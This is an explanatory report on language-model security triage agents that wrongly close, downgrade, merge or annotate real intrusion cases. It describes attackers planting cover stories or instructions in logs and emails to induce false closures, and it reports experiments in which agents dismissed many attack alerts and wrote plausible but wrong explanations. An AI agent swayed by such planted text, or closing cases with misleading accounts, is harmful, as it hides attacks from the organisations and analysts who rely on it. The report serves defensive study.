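# Manipulated security agents that falsely close or downgrade incidents

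## What does a security agent do when it closes a case?

Most large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their computers, accounts and email for signs of intrusion. The team works through a queue of warnings, most of them harmless, and decides which to investigate and which to close. In the last few years, software companies have begun to sell language-model agents that do part of this work. These triage agents read a warning, look for evidence and give a verdict. In some products, the agent also writes the verdict into the official record and closes the case.

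An agent with that power will sometimes close a real intrusion. It may make a mistake, as human analysts sometimes do, but attackers can also try to mislead it, because they write some of what it reads. Someone who breaks into a server chooses commands that are then recorded in the logs, and someone who sends a fraudulent email writes all of its text. An attacker can use this text to try to get the agent to file the intrusion as harmless.

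### From alert to closed case

Suppose an intruder gets into a web server and runs a command containing a program encoded in Base64, a way of writing any file as text. A detection tool on the server checks running commands against patterns typical of attacks. This command matches one, so the tool raises an alert, a single warning that gives the time, the machine, the account and the text of the command. The alert also has a severity rating, usually on a scale from informational or low up to high, which largely determines how soon anyone looks at it.

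The alert then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation and raises its own alerts from them. Related alerts form an incident, or case (the terms are interchangeable here), which is a record with a status, a severity, an owner, notes and links to other cases. Many organisations keep their cases in a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system, which also runs fixed response workflows, such as blocking an address and notifying a machine's owner. Vendors increasingly sell these functions as one product. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced case management and automated workflows as finished features of Defender, the company's security console, with the full range of SIEM functions in preview.

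An analyst now opens the case and has to decide whether the command was part of an attack. If it was, the alert is a true positive, and the case stays open while the team deals with the intruder. If the activity was harmless, the alert is a false positive, and the analyst closes the case. The detection tool has often described a harmless event correctly. For example, the command did contain a program, but the company's own deployment software ran it. The log line alone may not be enough to decide, so the analyst has to find out who ran the command and why.

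To close the case, the agent changes its status from open to resolved, classifies it as a "false positive", and adds a note giving the reason. This changes nothing on the server, so the intruder's program, if there is one, keeps running. But the case leaves the list that analysts work from. Anyone with access can reopen it, but they would need a reason to look at it again.

A false closure is any closing that takes a real attack out of the queue, whatever the cause. The term also covers lowering a case's severity or merging it into another case, where either has the same effect. If no open alert about the attack remains after triage, the result is a lost case, meaning that the organisation has stopped looking at an attack its tools detected. A false positive is a harmless event that a detection tool flagged, whereas a false closure happens one step later, when a person or an agent labels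 a true alert "false positive".

### Why closing is the tempting step to automate

Security teams receive more alerts than people can investigate. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that enterprises get upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. At ten minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take 500 hours, or more than sixty eight-hour shifts every day. The SANS Institute, a security training company, published the paper, which is about whether SOCs that refuse AI can survive. A heavy load strengthens the case for AI, so the figures are best read as a rough order of magnitude.

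Most items in the queue are also harmless. *Announcing Public Preview*, a post on Microsoft's Defender blog (cristinadagamah, 2025), states that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails employees report as suspicious are false positives. This makes closing the obvious step for a vendor to automate, since a program that correctly closes the harmless reports saves nearly all the labour. It also makes overall accuracy a poor measure of safety, because a program that closed every reported email unread would miss every attack and still be right more than 90% of the time.

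Even a fallible agent is arguably an improvement if nobody was ever going to look at half the alerts, because by examining all of them it may catch attacks that would otherwise be missed. But this comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because a wrong closure can mislead analysts later. An unexamined alert stays open, and an analyst who comes across a related alert the next week can see that nobody has examined it. Once an agent has closed the alert, the record contains a verdict and a written reason, and a busy analyst may well accept both without checking.

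Closing cases was partly automatic before language models arrived. Microsoft, for example, ships built-in tuning rules that suppress alerts from common benign activity. Such a rule applies only when an alert meets fixed conditions. Attackers who learn the conditions can shape their activity to fit them, but they cannot get an exception by writing a persuasive explanation. A triage agent is useful because it is not limited to fixed conditions. It weighs whatever it finds, including explanations, so it can handle cases that no rule covers, but text written by an attacker can also influence its decision.

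Two 2026 surveys measure adoption of AI security tools, but neither measures how many organisations let an agent close cases. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs now use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Elastic, which distributes the survey, sells SIEM software. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* cites a January 2026 survey by the research firm ETR, in which roughly half of the enterprises were buying or piloting Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff.

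### Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent

Microsoft documents one of its security agents in enough detail to follow the process. The agent began as the Phishing Triage Agent, which handled only emails that employees had reported. Microsoft made that version generally available, meaning a finished product on sale to customers, at its Ignite conference in November 2025. At the RSA Conference, a security trade event, it then combined phishing, identity and cloud alerts under a single Security Alert Triage Agent (Microsoft, 2026). As of May 2026, the email part was generally available and the identity and cloud parts were in preview.

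In that version, Microsoft lists one email alert (triggered by a user's report), three identity alerts, and more than fifty cloud alerts that mostly concern containers (the sealed packages in which much cloud software runs). Some are fairly routine, but misjudging others would be very bad. Those include a possible reverse shell (which gives an outsider control of a machine), the disabling of security tools, and an account that an attacker has taken over by trying common passwords on many users. The list also includes the Base64 command from the example above.

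The agent starts on its own when a supported alert appears. It assigns the alert to itself, adds an "Agent" tag to the incident and collects evidence. For a reported email, as Microsoft describes the earlier phishing version, this means analysing the body of the message, opening files and links in a safe environment, reviewing screenshots, consulting threat intelligence and searching the organisation's other security data. The agent then settles on one of two verdicts:

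| Verdict | Classification | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | True Positive | The incident stays open and in progress for an analyst |
| Harmless | False Positive | The agent resolves the alert |

The second outcome deliberately requires no analyst's approval, because approving every closure would give the customer back much of the work it wanted to be rid of. If the agent mistakes a harmless email for an attack, an analyst will open the incident and can correct the mistake. But if it mistakes an attack for a harmless email, the alert is already resolved, and nobody will see the mistake without going through resolved alerts.

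To let the agent do this, an administrator gives it an identity in the company's directory, preferably one created for it alone, and a short list of permissions. All but one are permissions to read security data, Security Copilot and, for email alerts, the messages themselves. The exception, "Alerts (manage)", lets the agent classify an alert and monitor its status so that nothing overrides it. Microsoft recommends granting no other permissions, following the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

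Least privilege is good advice, and it limits what a manipulated agent could do. The permissions on that list don't let this agent delete mail or create accounts, for example. But least privilege does little to prevent false closures, because closing alerts is the agent's task and the "Alerts (manage)" permission allows mistaken closures as well as correct ones.

The agent also records its reasons for each alert. The incident page shows a card with the verdict and the main evidence, and from there an analyst can open a diagram of the steps that led to it. Microsoft's audit logs also record the agent's decisions and actions. Analysts who disagree can change the classification, and for email alerts they can store their correction as a lesson for similar messages. This is a fuller record than many human analysts leave when they close a ticket. But a language model generates the explanation from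 the same evidence, so a misleading line that swayed the verdict may also appear in the explanation as a reason. Whether reviewers notice can be tested, and Microsoft has run a randomised trial of agent-assisted triage.

Other automation may also rely on the verdict. According to cristinadagamah, when the phishing agent is switched on, Defender's automated investigation feature uses the agent's output to search for similar threats. A wrong verdict of "harmless" would presumably leave that search without a starting point.

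In November 2026 Microsoft released Perception, a system that coordinates teams of security agents. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, counted four defensive "blue team" agents among those now generally available, including the Triage Agent. Microsoft (2026) reported that this agent covers about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, and it can also take in alerts from some other vendors' products. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (2026) traced the 80% to Microsoft's own analysis of about 8 million alerts and noted that it is an average, which no single customer should count on. The figure is the share of alerts on which the agent can reach a verdict and does not measure how many of those verdicts are right.

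Perception is a separate product from Security Copilot, with its own pricing, so its permissions and workflow may differ from those of the older agent. Microsoft promises least-privilege access, a log of every action and human approval before "critical actions" on Perception's product page. Isolating a laptop would plausibly count as critical. Marking an alert as harmless looks like a much smaller act, and Microsoft does not say whether it counts.

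### Planted text and borrowed authority

Indirect prompt injection is text that someone plants in data a model will read, in order to steer what the model does. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. For example, the vendor's instructions might tell the agent to decide whether a command is malicious, and the next text the agent reads is the command, which the intruder wrote. Developers can mark where the evidence begins and train models to treat it as data, but the model still has to read it to do its job, and what it reads can influence it. An attacker-writable field is any log or case field whose content an outsider can choose, such as a command line, the body of an email or the user-agent string with which a browser identifies itself to a website. Testing an agent before deployment offers limited protection, because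 an agent that looks safe when someone creates it may encounter malicious instructions once it starts to handle files and connected systems (RCPmag, 2026).

Planted text matters so much here because of what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that acts on such text is what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone else. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so it had permission to write there. The directory also held the system's billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save some output and gave the billing file as the destination. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, it overwrote the billing records.

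A triage agent is in much the same position. The intruder on the web server has no account in the case system and could not close an alert there, but the agent can. If text in the command line leads the agent to resolve the alert, the case system receives an ordinary request from an identity with the right permission and carries it out. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into the agent. Microsoft warns of the same pattern in its security material, where attackers exploit delegated permissions to manipulate agents without compromising them directly. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* reports a variant in which the planted text is in the description of one of the agent's tools, and the harmful actions then look like legitimate tool calls. Access controls are of limited use against either attack because they check who is making a request, not why.

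### Induced closures and honest mistakes

A false closure can therefore come about in two ways. One is an honest mistake, which no one tried to cause. For example, the agent might mistake the Base64 command for one of the similar commands that the company's deployment software runs every night, and resolve the alert although the intrusion is real. The other is an induced closure, which an attacker causes through text the agent reads. An intruder who expects an agent to read the log might add words to the command that lead the agent to judge it harmless. These words need not be an instruction. A cover story, meaning a plausible but false innocent explanation written as ordinary data, might work just as well.

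An honest mistake and an induced closure can look identical in the case system, with the same status, the same classification and a fluent explanation. But they pose different risks. A company can estimate how often its agent makes honest mistakes by having people recheck a random sample of closed cases, and the estimate should hold as long as the alerts and the agent stay much the same. Induced closures have no such stable rate, because attackers choose which alerts to target, can keep trying new wordings, and will presumably reuse whatever works. An agent with an excellent record on ordinary traffic might still fail nearly every time against one particular phrase, and the random sample would not reveal this until somebody used the phrase.

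The two kinds of error also need different remedies. Better evidence about the company's own software would help with the first, but it may do little for the second if the agent keeps giving weight to the intruder's account of events.

An intruder may plant text in a command whose alert the agent would have closed anyway, because the command resembled the nightly deployment. Such a closure is hardly an honest mistake, since the intruder tried to cause it, but it is not an induced closure either, since the text made no difference. Suspicious words in the log of a closed case are therefore good evidence of an attempt. To call the closure induced, an investigator would also need to know what the agent would have decided without them.

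## How can one change to a case hide an attack?

A wrong verdict does little harm until the agent writes it to the case. The agent can then hide an attack by closing the case as a false positive, lowering its severity, merging it into a harmless case, or adding a false explanation. Analysts make all four kinds of edit every day, so none looks odd on its own. The edits differ in who stops seeing the attack and how hard they are to reverse.

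To compare them, suppose that the intruder on the web server sets off four alerts in one afternoon. The severities are invented.

| Time | Alert | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | A command contains an encoded program | Medium |
| 14:10 | A possible reverse shell gives an outsider control of the machine | High |
| 14:25 | A process reads a token that lets programs log in to other services | Medium |
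| 15:40 | The server connects to an unfamiliar address | Low |

Defender groups the four alerts into one incident. According to Microsoft, a Defender incident takes the severity of its most severe alert, so this one is high. The same server has a second open incident, made up of ten harmless, low-severity alerts that the company's deployment software set off. Neither incident has an owner or a classification yet.

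### Closing the case as a false positive

An agent can close one alert or the whole incident. Microsoft's triage agent works alert by alert. If it wrongly resolves the alert for the encoded command, three alerts stay open and the incident stays in the queue. A column in the queue shows the number of active alerts out of the total (pri2agarwalz, 2025, *Deep Dive*). Because closing one alert can leave the incident open, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a study of simulated attacks on a large company's network, counts closed alerts separately from lost cases.

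Resolving the incident closes the whole case in one step, because Defender also resolves every active alert linked to it. An agent that judged the whole incident by its first alert would close the reverse shell alert too, though nobody had looked at it.

The change can set a determination, a subcategory such as "clean" or "line of business application", along with the status, classification and note. Defender updates the time of the last change and the identity that made it. According to Microsoft's documentation, other software can set the status, severity and note in a single request to Defender's programming interface (API).

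Most analysts then stop seeing the incident. According to Microsoft, Defender's queue by default lists only incidents that are new or in progress and rated low severity or higher. Anyone can still find a resolved incident by changing the filter. Google's *Resolve and close cases* explains that analysts using its security product also have to filter for closed cases to see them, and that closing a case requires a reason and a root cause. The required reason is a weak safeguard against a mistaken language model, which can write a plausible reason for almost anything. Users can also close up to 50 cases at once from Google's search page.

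Closing a case also stops its response timer. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* gives default deadlines of 60 minutes for a high-severity case, 720 for medium and 1,440 for low, measured from when the case is created. A case still open at its deadline is late. A false closure within the hour therefore counts as work done on time, and may even improve the team's response figures.

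In ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use to assign and track work, closing one case can affect others. When someone closes a parent incident, ServiceNow cancels the response tasks of its child incidents and closes any child that has no other type of task, according to ServiceNow's *Close security incidents*. If an analyst had opened a child incident for the stolen token, with a task to replace it, closing the parent would cancel that task. ServiceNow blocks closure while a post-incident review is incomplete, but users can cancel the outstanding reviews.

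Reversing a closure is easier in Defender than in ServiceNow. In Defender, an analyst can set the incident back to active, although Microsoft's instructions for managing incidents don't make clear whether the linked alerts reopen too. In *Is it possible to reopen a Security Incident Response (SIR) record*, a forum thread about ServiceNow, jorgevargas asked why a reopened incident did not behave like an open one. Other users replied that closure triggers workflows, task changes and field locks, and that changing the state back reverses none of them. One recommended opening a new incident and linking it to the one closed too early. These answers come from practitioners on a forum, but they agree with one another, and they suggest that a team may catch a false closure and still have to restart the response by hand.

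### Lowering the severity

A downgrade changes a single field, the incident's severity. If the agent lowers the web server incident from high to informational, the incident stays active, all four alerts stay open, and nothing is marked harmless. But the default queue leaves out informational incidents, so an analyst working from it no longer sees this one. Lowering the severity only to "low" would keep the incident in the queue, probably further down. Defender also gives each incident a priority score from 0 to 100, based partly on severity. The score also depends on the rarity of the alerts and the importance of the machine, which might keep it fairly high despite the downgrade.

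A downgrade may also extend a case's deadline. By default, Splunk allows a day for a low-severity case and an hour for a high-severity one. If the system recalculates the deadline after a downgrade, the intruder gains most of a day before the case counts as late.

Email notifications are harder to silence this way. According to Microsoft, Defender's notification rules use the severity of the alerts, so changing the incident's rating doesn't necessarily affect them. Someone might already have received an email about the reverse shell. But if a team has chosen to get only one email per incident, later alerts in the same incident would not trigger another.

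The incident itself holds little evidence of the change. Microsoft's *incident resource type* lists the fields that other software can read. They include the current severity, the identity that last changed the incident and the time of that change, but not the previous severity. They also include a field for explaining a resolution, but none for explaining a downgrade. The history is in the incident's activity log, so an analyst has to look there to see it. Anyone who notices the change can restore the old severity in a few seconds.

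Not every agent makes this kind of change. Microsoft says its own triage agent changes an alert's classification and status, but doesn't mention severity. The risk applies more to agents that a company builds itself or buys from another vendor and connects to the API.

### Merging the attack into a harmless case

Defender automatically merges incidents that appear related, for example because they involve the same device or file, or because their events form a known attack sequence. Analysts can also merge up to five incidents at a time by hand. Software can merge incidents through the API, where only the incident numbers are required and the comment and reason are optional, according to Microsoft.

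According to Microsoft, when two incidents are merged, Defender moves the alerts and tags of one (the source) into the other (the target) and closes the source. The source disappears from the Defender portal, and old links to it lead to the target. In the API, its status becomes "redirected", and the redirectIncidentId field gives the target's number. The source is still readable in the Azure portal, the older home of Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM product. The source's comments stay there unless the customer has a preview feature that moves them to the target. Microsoft will end support for Sentinel in the Azure portal after March 31, 2027.

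Suppose the web server incident becomes the source and the deployment incident the target. The agent cannot choose this, because Defender sets the direction even for manual merges. The deployment incident now has fourteen open alerts. Its severity should rise to high because it now contains the reverse shell, so the merge may draw attention to it at first. But if an analyst recognises the deployment alerts, checks two or three and resolves the incident, that also resolves the four real alerts. An agent could make the same mistake.

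A merge can also disable other automation. Defender may rename the target incident, even if an analyst had given it a custom name, and any automation rule that depends on the old name then no longer runs. Microsoft advises customers not to write rules that depend on incident names.

Defender doesn't merge two incidents if either is already closed, so an agent cannot simply merge an open incident into a resolved one. It also doesn't merge incidents if they have different owners or classifications, or if the result would contain too many entities, such as users and devices. Analysts can remove some of these obstacles, for example by clearing an owner, and then merge the incidents by hand.

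TheHive, a case system from StrangeBee, is more permissive. It lets users merge alerts into closed cases unless an administrator turns this off, according to StrangeBee's *Prevent Users from Merging Alerts into Closed Cases*. An agent with ordinary user rights could therefore put a new alert into a case that nobody is working on. Merging two cases is safer in one respect, since the combined case takes the higher severity and the status "New" even if both originals were closed. But StrangeBee's *Merge Cases* also warns that TheHive deletes both originals and that users can't undo the merge. Palo Alto Networks' *Merge a case* explains that Cortex, a competing product, permanently deletes the source case and its context data.

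Microsoft documents how an analyst can repair a merge in Defender by moving alerts to another incident or a new one. The analyst first has to work out which four of the fourteen alerts belong to the attack. An unwanted merge may not arouse suspicion, because Defender's automatic merging already produces some. In *How to stop incidents merging under new incident (MultiStage) in defender*, smavrakis (2025) complained that Defender kept combining separate custom alerts into one incident, which made them harder to investigate.

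### Writing a false note

A false note changes only the text of a case. In Defender, anyone working on an incident can add comments of up to 30,000 characters, and whoever resolves it can add a resolution note. That note appears in the activity log and in the details panel of the resolved incident, where a later reader will probably look first.

A comment can hide an attack only if someone acts on it. If the agent adds a comment attributing all four open alerts in the web server incident to a planned deployment, the incident stays in the queue at high severity. But an analyst on the next shift may believe the comment and close the incident. The closure then appears under the analyst's name, so a reviewer looking for the agent's errors might skip it.

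The note also hides where its information came from. In the log, the innocent explanation was part of a command that an unknown user had typed. Once the agent repeats it in a comment, it appears under the identity of a security tool, and a second agent that reads the case may well give it more weight than it would have in the log.

Some products now write these notes automatically. Redd, a ServiceNow employee, announced an agent that helps complete the post-incident analysis, closure notes and close code, so that a single command can wrap up an incident. This saves tedious work, but a mistaken agent could produce both the decision and the text people later use to judge it. According to ServiceNow's *Generate closure notes for a security incident with Now Assist*, the company's AI assistant leaves the close code and notes unchanged if somebody has already filled them in, so an earlier false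 note would stay.

Where a mistake in a note is visible, an analyst can easily correct it by adding a comment that contradicts it. Both the note and the comment remain in the incident's history. Copies of the note elsewhere may need separate correction.

### How a closure reaches another system

Many organisations detect attacks in one product and handle them in another, with software that syncs the two records, so a change in one system can change the other. ServiceNow's *Automate incident updates and closures* describes optional settings for linking its security incidents to Defender's. With the closure setting on, closing the ServiceNow incident also closes the Defender incident and posts a comment there. An administrator can also map each ServiceNow close code to a Defender classification.

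If the agent closes the web server incident in ServiceNow with the code "False positive", the integration could mark the Defender incident as a false positive and resolve it. Defender would then resolve the four linked alerts. The agent needs no Defender permissions for this, because the integration makes the change with its own permissions. An administrator who checked only the agent's Defender permissions would wrongly conclude that it could not close anything there.

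Notes can also sync in both directions. ServiceNow's notes appear in Defender with the prefix "Comment from ServiceNow", which shows the system they came from but not whether a person or an agent wrote them. ServiceNow does not update its closed incidents with new data from Defender. Its settings form has an option to close the Defender incident but none to reopen it, so an analyst who reopens the incident in ServiceNow would presumably have to reopen it in Defender too.

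ServiceNow's *Define filter and aggregation criteria* explains that an administrator can also have the integration add an incoming Defender incident to an open security incident when chosen fields match. If the server name were the only chosen field, the attack could end up in the deployment ticket without any agent merging it. An optional work note records the addition and links to the new incident's details.

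Merges inside Defender are harder to copy correctly to an outside ticket system. Microsoft says most organisations with such a system copy incidents but not alerts. After a merge, the source incident is closed and contains no alerts. A simple integration would close the matching ticket and leave the deployment ticket unchanged, with no mention of a reverse shell. Microsoft recommends linking the old ticket to the target, adding a comment to the target's ticket and possibly raising its severity. Without those steps, a merge that made the incident more prominent in Defender could hide it from everyone who works from tickets.

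### What remains visible after each write

For the invented intrusion, with Defender's default view and no automatic copying to another system, the results look like this:

| Write | Alerts still open | In the default queue? | Where to find the attack | How to reverse the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the incident as a false positive | 0 of 4 | No | Among resolved incidents | Reopen the incident and check its alerts |
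| Lower it to informational | 4 of 4 | No | Among active informational incidents | Restore the old severity |
| Merge it into the deployment incident | All 14, including the 4 real ones | Yes, as part of the deployment incident | Among ten harmless alerts | Move the four alerts out |
| Add a false note | 4 of 4 | Yes, at high severity | In its original place | Add a correction |

Of the four, the downgrade is the hardest to notice. Like a closure, it takes the incident off the list most analysts use, but the incident stays officially open. If the company rechecks a random sample of closed cases, the sample will never include this one. A count of lost cases would also miss it, because all four alerts are open. There is no verdict to dispute, and the setting that copies closures from ServiceNow doesn't apply because nothing was closed.

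This ranking depends on the default filter. A team that lists informational incidents, or uses a separate list of alerts, might notice the downgrade quickly. A missed deadline could also expose it, but a closed case never becomes overdue. A false closure may well stay hidden longer as a result, although it leaves a clearer verdict to review. A merge is the hardest change to reverse, especially where the software deletes the original case. The note is the least effective on its own and works only if somebody believes it.

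### What happens to the next alert

The intruder is still on the server and may set off a fifth alert the next day. In Defender, resolved incidents do not reopen or merge with others, so if the fifth alert starts a new incident, an analyst who opens it will not find the first four alerts there. Even if the analyst reopens the old incident, the two may stay separate, because Defender also does not merge an incident classified as a false positive with one classified as a true positive. Microsoft's triage agent won't correct the wrong label unprompted, since it does not triage alerts that are already resolved. Microsoft warns customers about this when they set up the agent.

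Other systems let administrators choose whether a related alert reopens a closed case. Google's product, for example, can group alerts that share an identifier from their source. If the earlier case is closed, the product opens a new one by default, but an administrator can set it to reopen the old case and add the alert. Google's *Configure alert grouping* recommends reopening, mainly to avoid duplicates. Reopening also gives the analyst the earlier evidence, but it includes the old verdict and its explanation, which may prejudice the second investigation.

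Closing an alert can also affect whether a later event raises one. Elastic's software can suppress repeated alerts by grouping matching events under the first alert for a set time. Closing that alert normally ends the suppression, so the next matching event raises a new alert. But Elastic's *Suppress detection alerts* describes a setting that continues the suppression until the time is up. With that setting, if an agent wrongly closed the first alert, an intruder could repeat the same action without raising another until the period ended. In Elastic's example the period is five minutes, which would matter little, but a longer one would give the intruder more time.

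### When old closures become examples

Security teams and some of their software learn from closed cases. Microsoft tells customers that classifying incidents helps tune Defender's detection over time. ServiceNow can turn a post-incident review into a draft knowledge base article. If the review repeats a false explanation, staff may find that explanation in the article when they investigate a similar alert months later.

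Microsoft's triage agent reuses past decisions more directly, through lessons that analysts can store for it. An analyst can preview each lesson before saving it, and the agent then uses it as supporting evidence when it classifies similar alerts. The agent's own false closures do not become lessons automatically, but a misleading explanation could still persuade an analyst to approve a false lesson. Microsoft checks that new feedback is relevant and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback. This might catch a false lesson that contradicts a good one, but if the false lesson came first, the check could flag the later correction instead.

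Wrong verdicts can also lead to errors in detection rules. In Canale's simulation, the software spent a learning period recording which rules in one set reacted to harmless activity by particular users, machines or services. It then suppressed those combinations, much as a security team keeps a list of exceptions. The simulator knew which activity was harmless, but a company has to rely largely on its past verdicts. If it treated the closed web server incident as harmless, it might create an exception for the commands the intruder uses. Canale also trained a small triage model on labelled past alerts. A company that did the same with its own history would be training the model on old closures.

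Canale found that even without false closures, tuning cut recall, the share of attacks found, by two thirds on types of attack that were not available during tuning. This result concerns unfamiliar attacks, so it doesn't measure how much damage a few false labels would do. But it shows that a list of exceptions can make the rules miss many attacks even when every entry describes harmless activity.

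## How often do agents close real attacks when no one is manipulating them?

In simulations, agents close real attacks quite often. In two experiments from late 2026, language models wrongly dismissed between 36% and 70% of the alerts that attacks had set off, even though the logs contained little or nothing meant to mislead them. The models missed a smaller share of attacks entirely, because one attack often sets off several alerts. In one of the two experiments, a redesigned agent dismissed only 3% of these alerts, so the high rates are not inevitable.

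### Canale's simulated company

Outsiders can't study the logs of a very large technology company, so Canale simulated one, using what Google has published about its systems. The company has 200 employees, 343 laptops and workstations, and 23 services running on 166 servers. Its 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale added attacks of 26 types, such as an account used from two distant cities within an hour, and labelled every event that belonged to an attack. The simulation also contains harmless activity that resembles these attacks, such as engineers using emergency access to fix outages, nightly backups copying large amounts of data, and performance tools attaching to running programs as some malware does.

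The language model receives only alerts, which ordinary detection software creates by combining suspicious signals about the same person or machine. In the main test, Canale scored a day and a half of activity containing 73 attacks. The detection software raised alerts about 39 of them and missed the other 34, which no triage model could have recovered. Of the 114 alerts it raised, 65 were real and 49 were false positives.

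For each alert, the model receives up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as the employee's role and usual working hours. It answers "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A "benign" answer with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

Canale's counts of wrongly closed alerts and of lost cases, in which the attack has no open alert left, came out differently:

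| Setup | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite on every alert | 2.7 | 31 of 59 (53%) | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 on every alert | 3.3 | 21 of 59 (36%) | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Cascade with Gemini 4 | 2.0 | 22 of 59 (37%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 (39%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |

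When Canale called them on every alert, both Gemini models removed about 90% of the false positives but also lost about a third or more of the detected attacks. The cascade sends rare, severe signals straight to analysts and leaves the rest to the model. It was slightly worse than Gemini 4 alone when measured by closed attack alerts, with one more closed, but it lost three fewer cases.

The version with search tools could look up further events instead of relying on the 25 it was given. It also missed nine cases, but it passed on nearly three times as many false positives as plain Gemini 4. Tools helped the weaker flash-lite more, raising the share of all attacks that reached analysts from 30% to 47%, though false positives rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

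Whether this is a good trade depends on what the team would do without the model. If it can read all 76 alerts a day, using the model means missing attacks it would have seen. If it can't, it could read the alerts in order of the detection software's risk score. Stopping at ten false positives a day, it would have found 41% of the attacks in this test, against 37% with Gemini 4 and 30% with flash-lite. This comparison favors sorting by score, because Canale picked the stopping point knowing the right answers, and ten false positives a day is still more than three. But it suggests that the model's advantage over a sorted list is smaller than the 90% figure implies.

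Every event the models cited was in the alert, so invented evidence does not explain their errors in these cases. When Gemini 4 judged real attacks, 68% of the events it cited belonged to the attack. Asking again would not have helped much, since a repeated run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, including those from the warm-up period. Gemini 4 did change its verdict on an alert in a later test. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The two models scored 0.25 and 0.18, and a forecaster who answered 50% every time would get 0.25.

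With only 39 cases, the 95% confidence interval around Gemini 4's 31% runs from about 19% to 46%. The simulated company faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real company of 200 people would, so the share of cases lost is more informative than the number lost.

The test also included some manipulation, because Canale had put instruction-like text into 10% of the fields that attackers can write to. A paired comparison found that this text hardly ever changed a verdict. On a separate set of attacks with no planted text, flash-lite closed 19 of 46 and Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28. Gemini 4's error rate without manipulation may therefore be well below 31%, but it isn't close to zero.

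### Agents that have to find their own evidence

Most of Canale's setups give the model its evidence, whereas an analyst has to look for it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested how well agents do this search with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working copy of Wazuh, a SIEM system, which raised alerts as it would in a real company. An agent starts with a single alert and has to query the SIEM for any further evidence. The test used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack and 1,022 were harmless.

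The researchers compared five common ways of organising such an agent. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so newer models might do better.

| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | About half |
| Self-Refine | Reviews its own verdict and may revise it | About half |
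| Self-Consistency | Runs three investigations and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 70.2% |

The simplest approach did best. It also used the fewest tokens (the fragments of text that models process), about 5,000 per alert, while the worst approach used more than 33,000.

The benchmark records every search, so Tsegai and colleagues could see where the investigations went wrong. The clearest pattern was that agents tended to close alerts when their searches returned nothing. An empty result might mean that the activity was isolated and harmless, but it might also mean that the agent had searched for the wrong address or the wrong hour. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. This habit is hard to notice in everyday use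 because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, 937 closures made after every search came back empty were correct and 211 were wrong, so an agent that closed whenever it found nothing would look right about 80% of the time.

Self-review made verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, which reduced the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, it found no new records and only reinterpreted the old ones.

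The agents also ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before handing it to an analyst, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again. In four of the five approaches, fewer searches had returned anything before a closure than before a handoff.

Most of these misses were avoidable. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one of the five approaches, all of which used the same model and search tools. Only three attack alerts had a log line identical to a harmless one, apart from the time and process number.

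They then built an agent, AIDA, in which one model investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The third model can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was complete enough to justify closing. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, only slightly more than the 18.0% that were attacks.

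The debate between models may add little to AIDA's detection rate. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigating model alone caught 92.6% of them, the same share as the full system, while the other two models mainly reduced false positives. It may matter more that the investigating model records an empty search as an open question unless the result supports a harmless explanation. The researchers also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which probably helped. Still, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a recording of a different attack.

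These percentages can be compared with Canale's closed alerts, but not with the lost cases. All 225 attack alerts came from one intruder's campaign, and even the worst approach left 67 of them open, so by Canale's measure none of the five approaches would have lost the case. But the alerts are not equally important. Nearly all concerned an intruder probing a website, and only two concerned the later step of gaining administrator rights. AIDA missed one of those two. An analyst who saw only the website alerts might conclude that the intruder never got past probing.

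### Agents that act too readily

Not every experiment finds that agents tend to do too little. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on responding to simulated intrusions. Each intrusion begins with a phishing email, after which the attacker uses a stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The agent has 15 steps to read logs and emails, disconnect machines from the network, block web domains or reset accounts.

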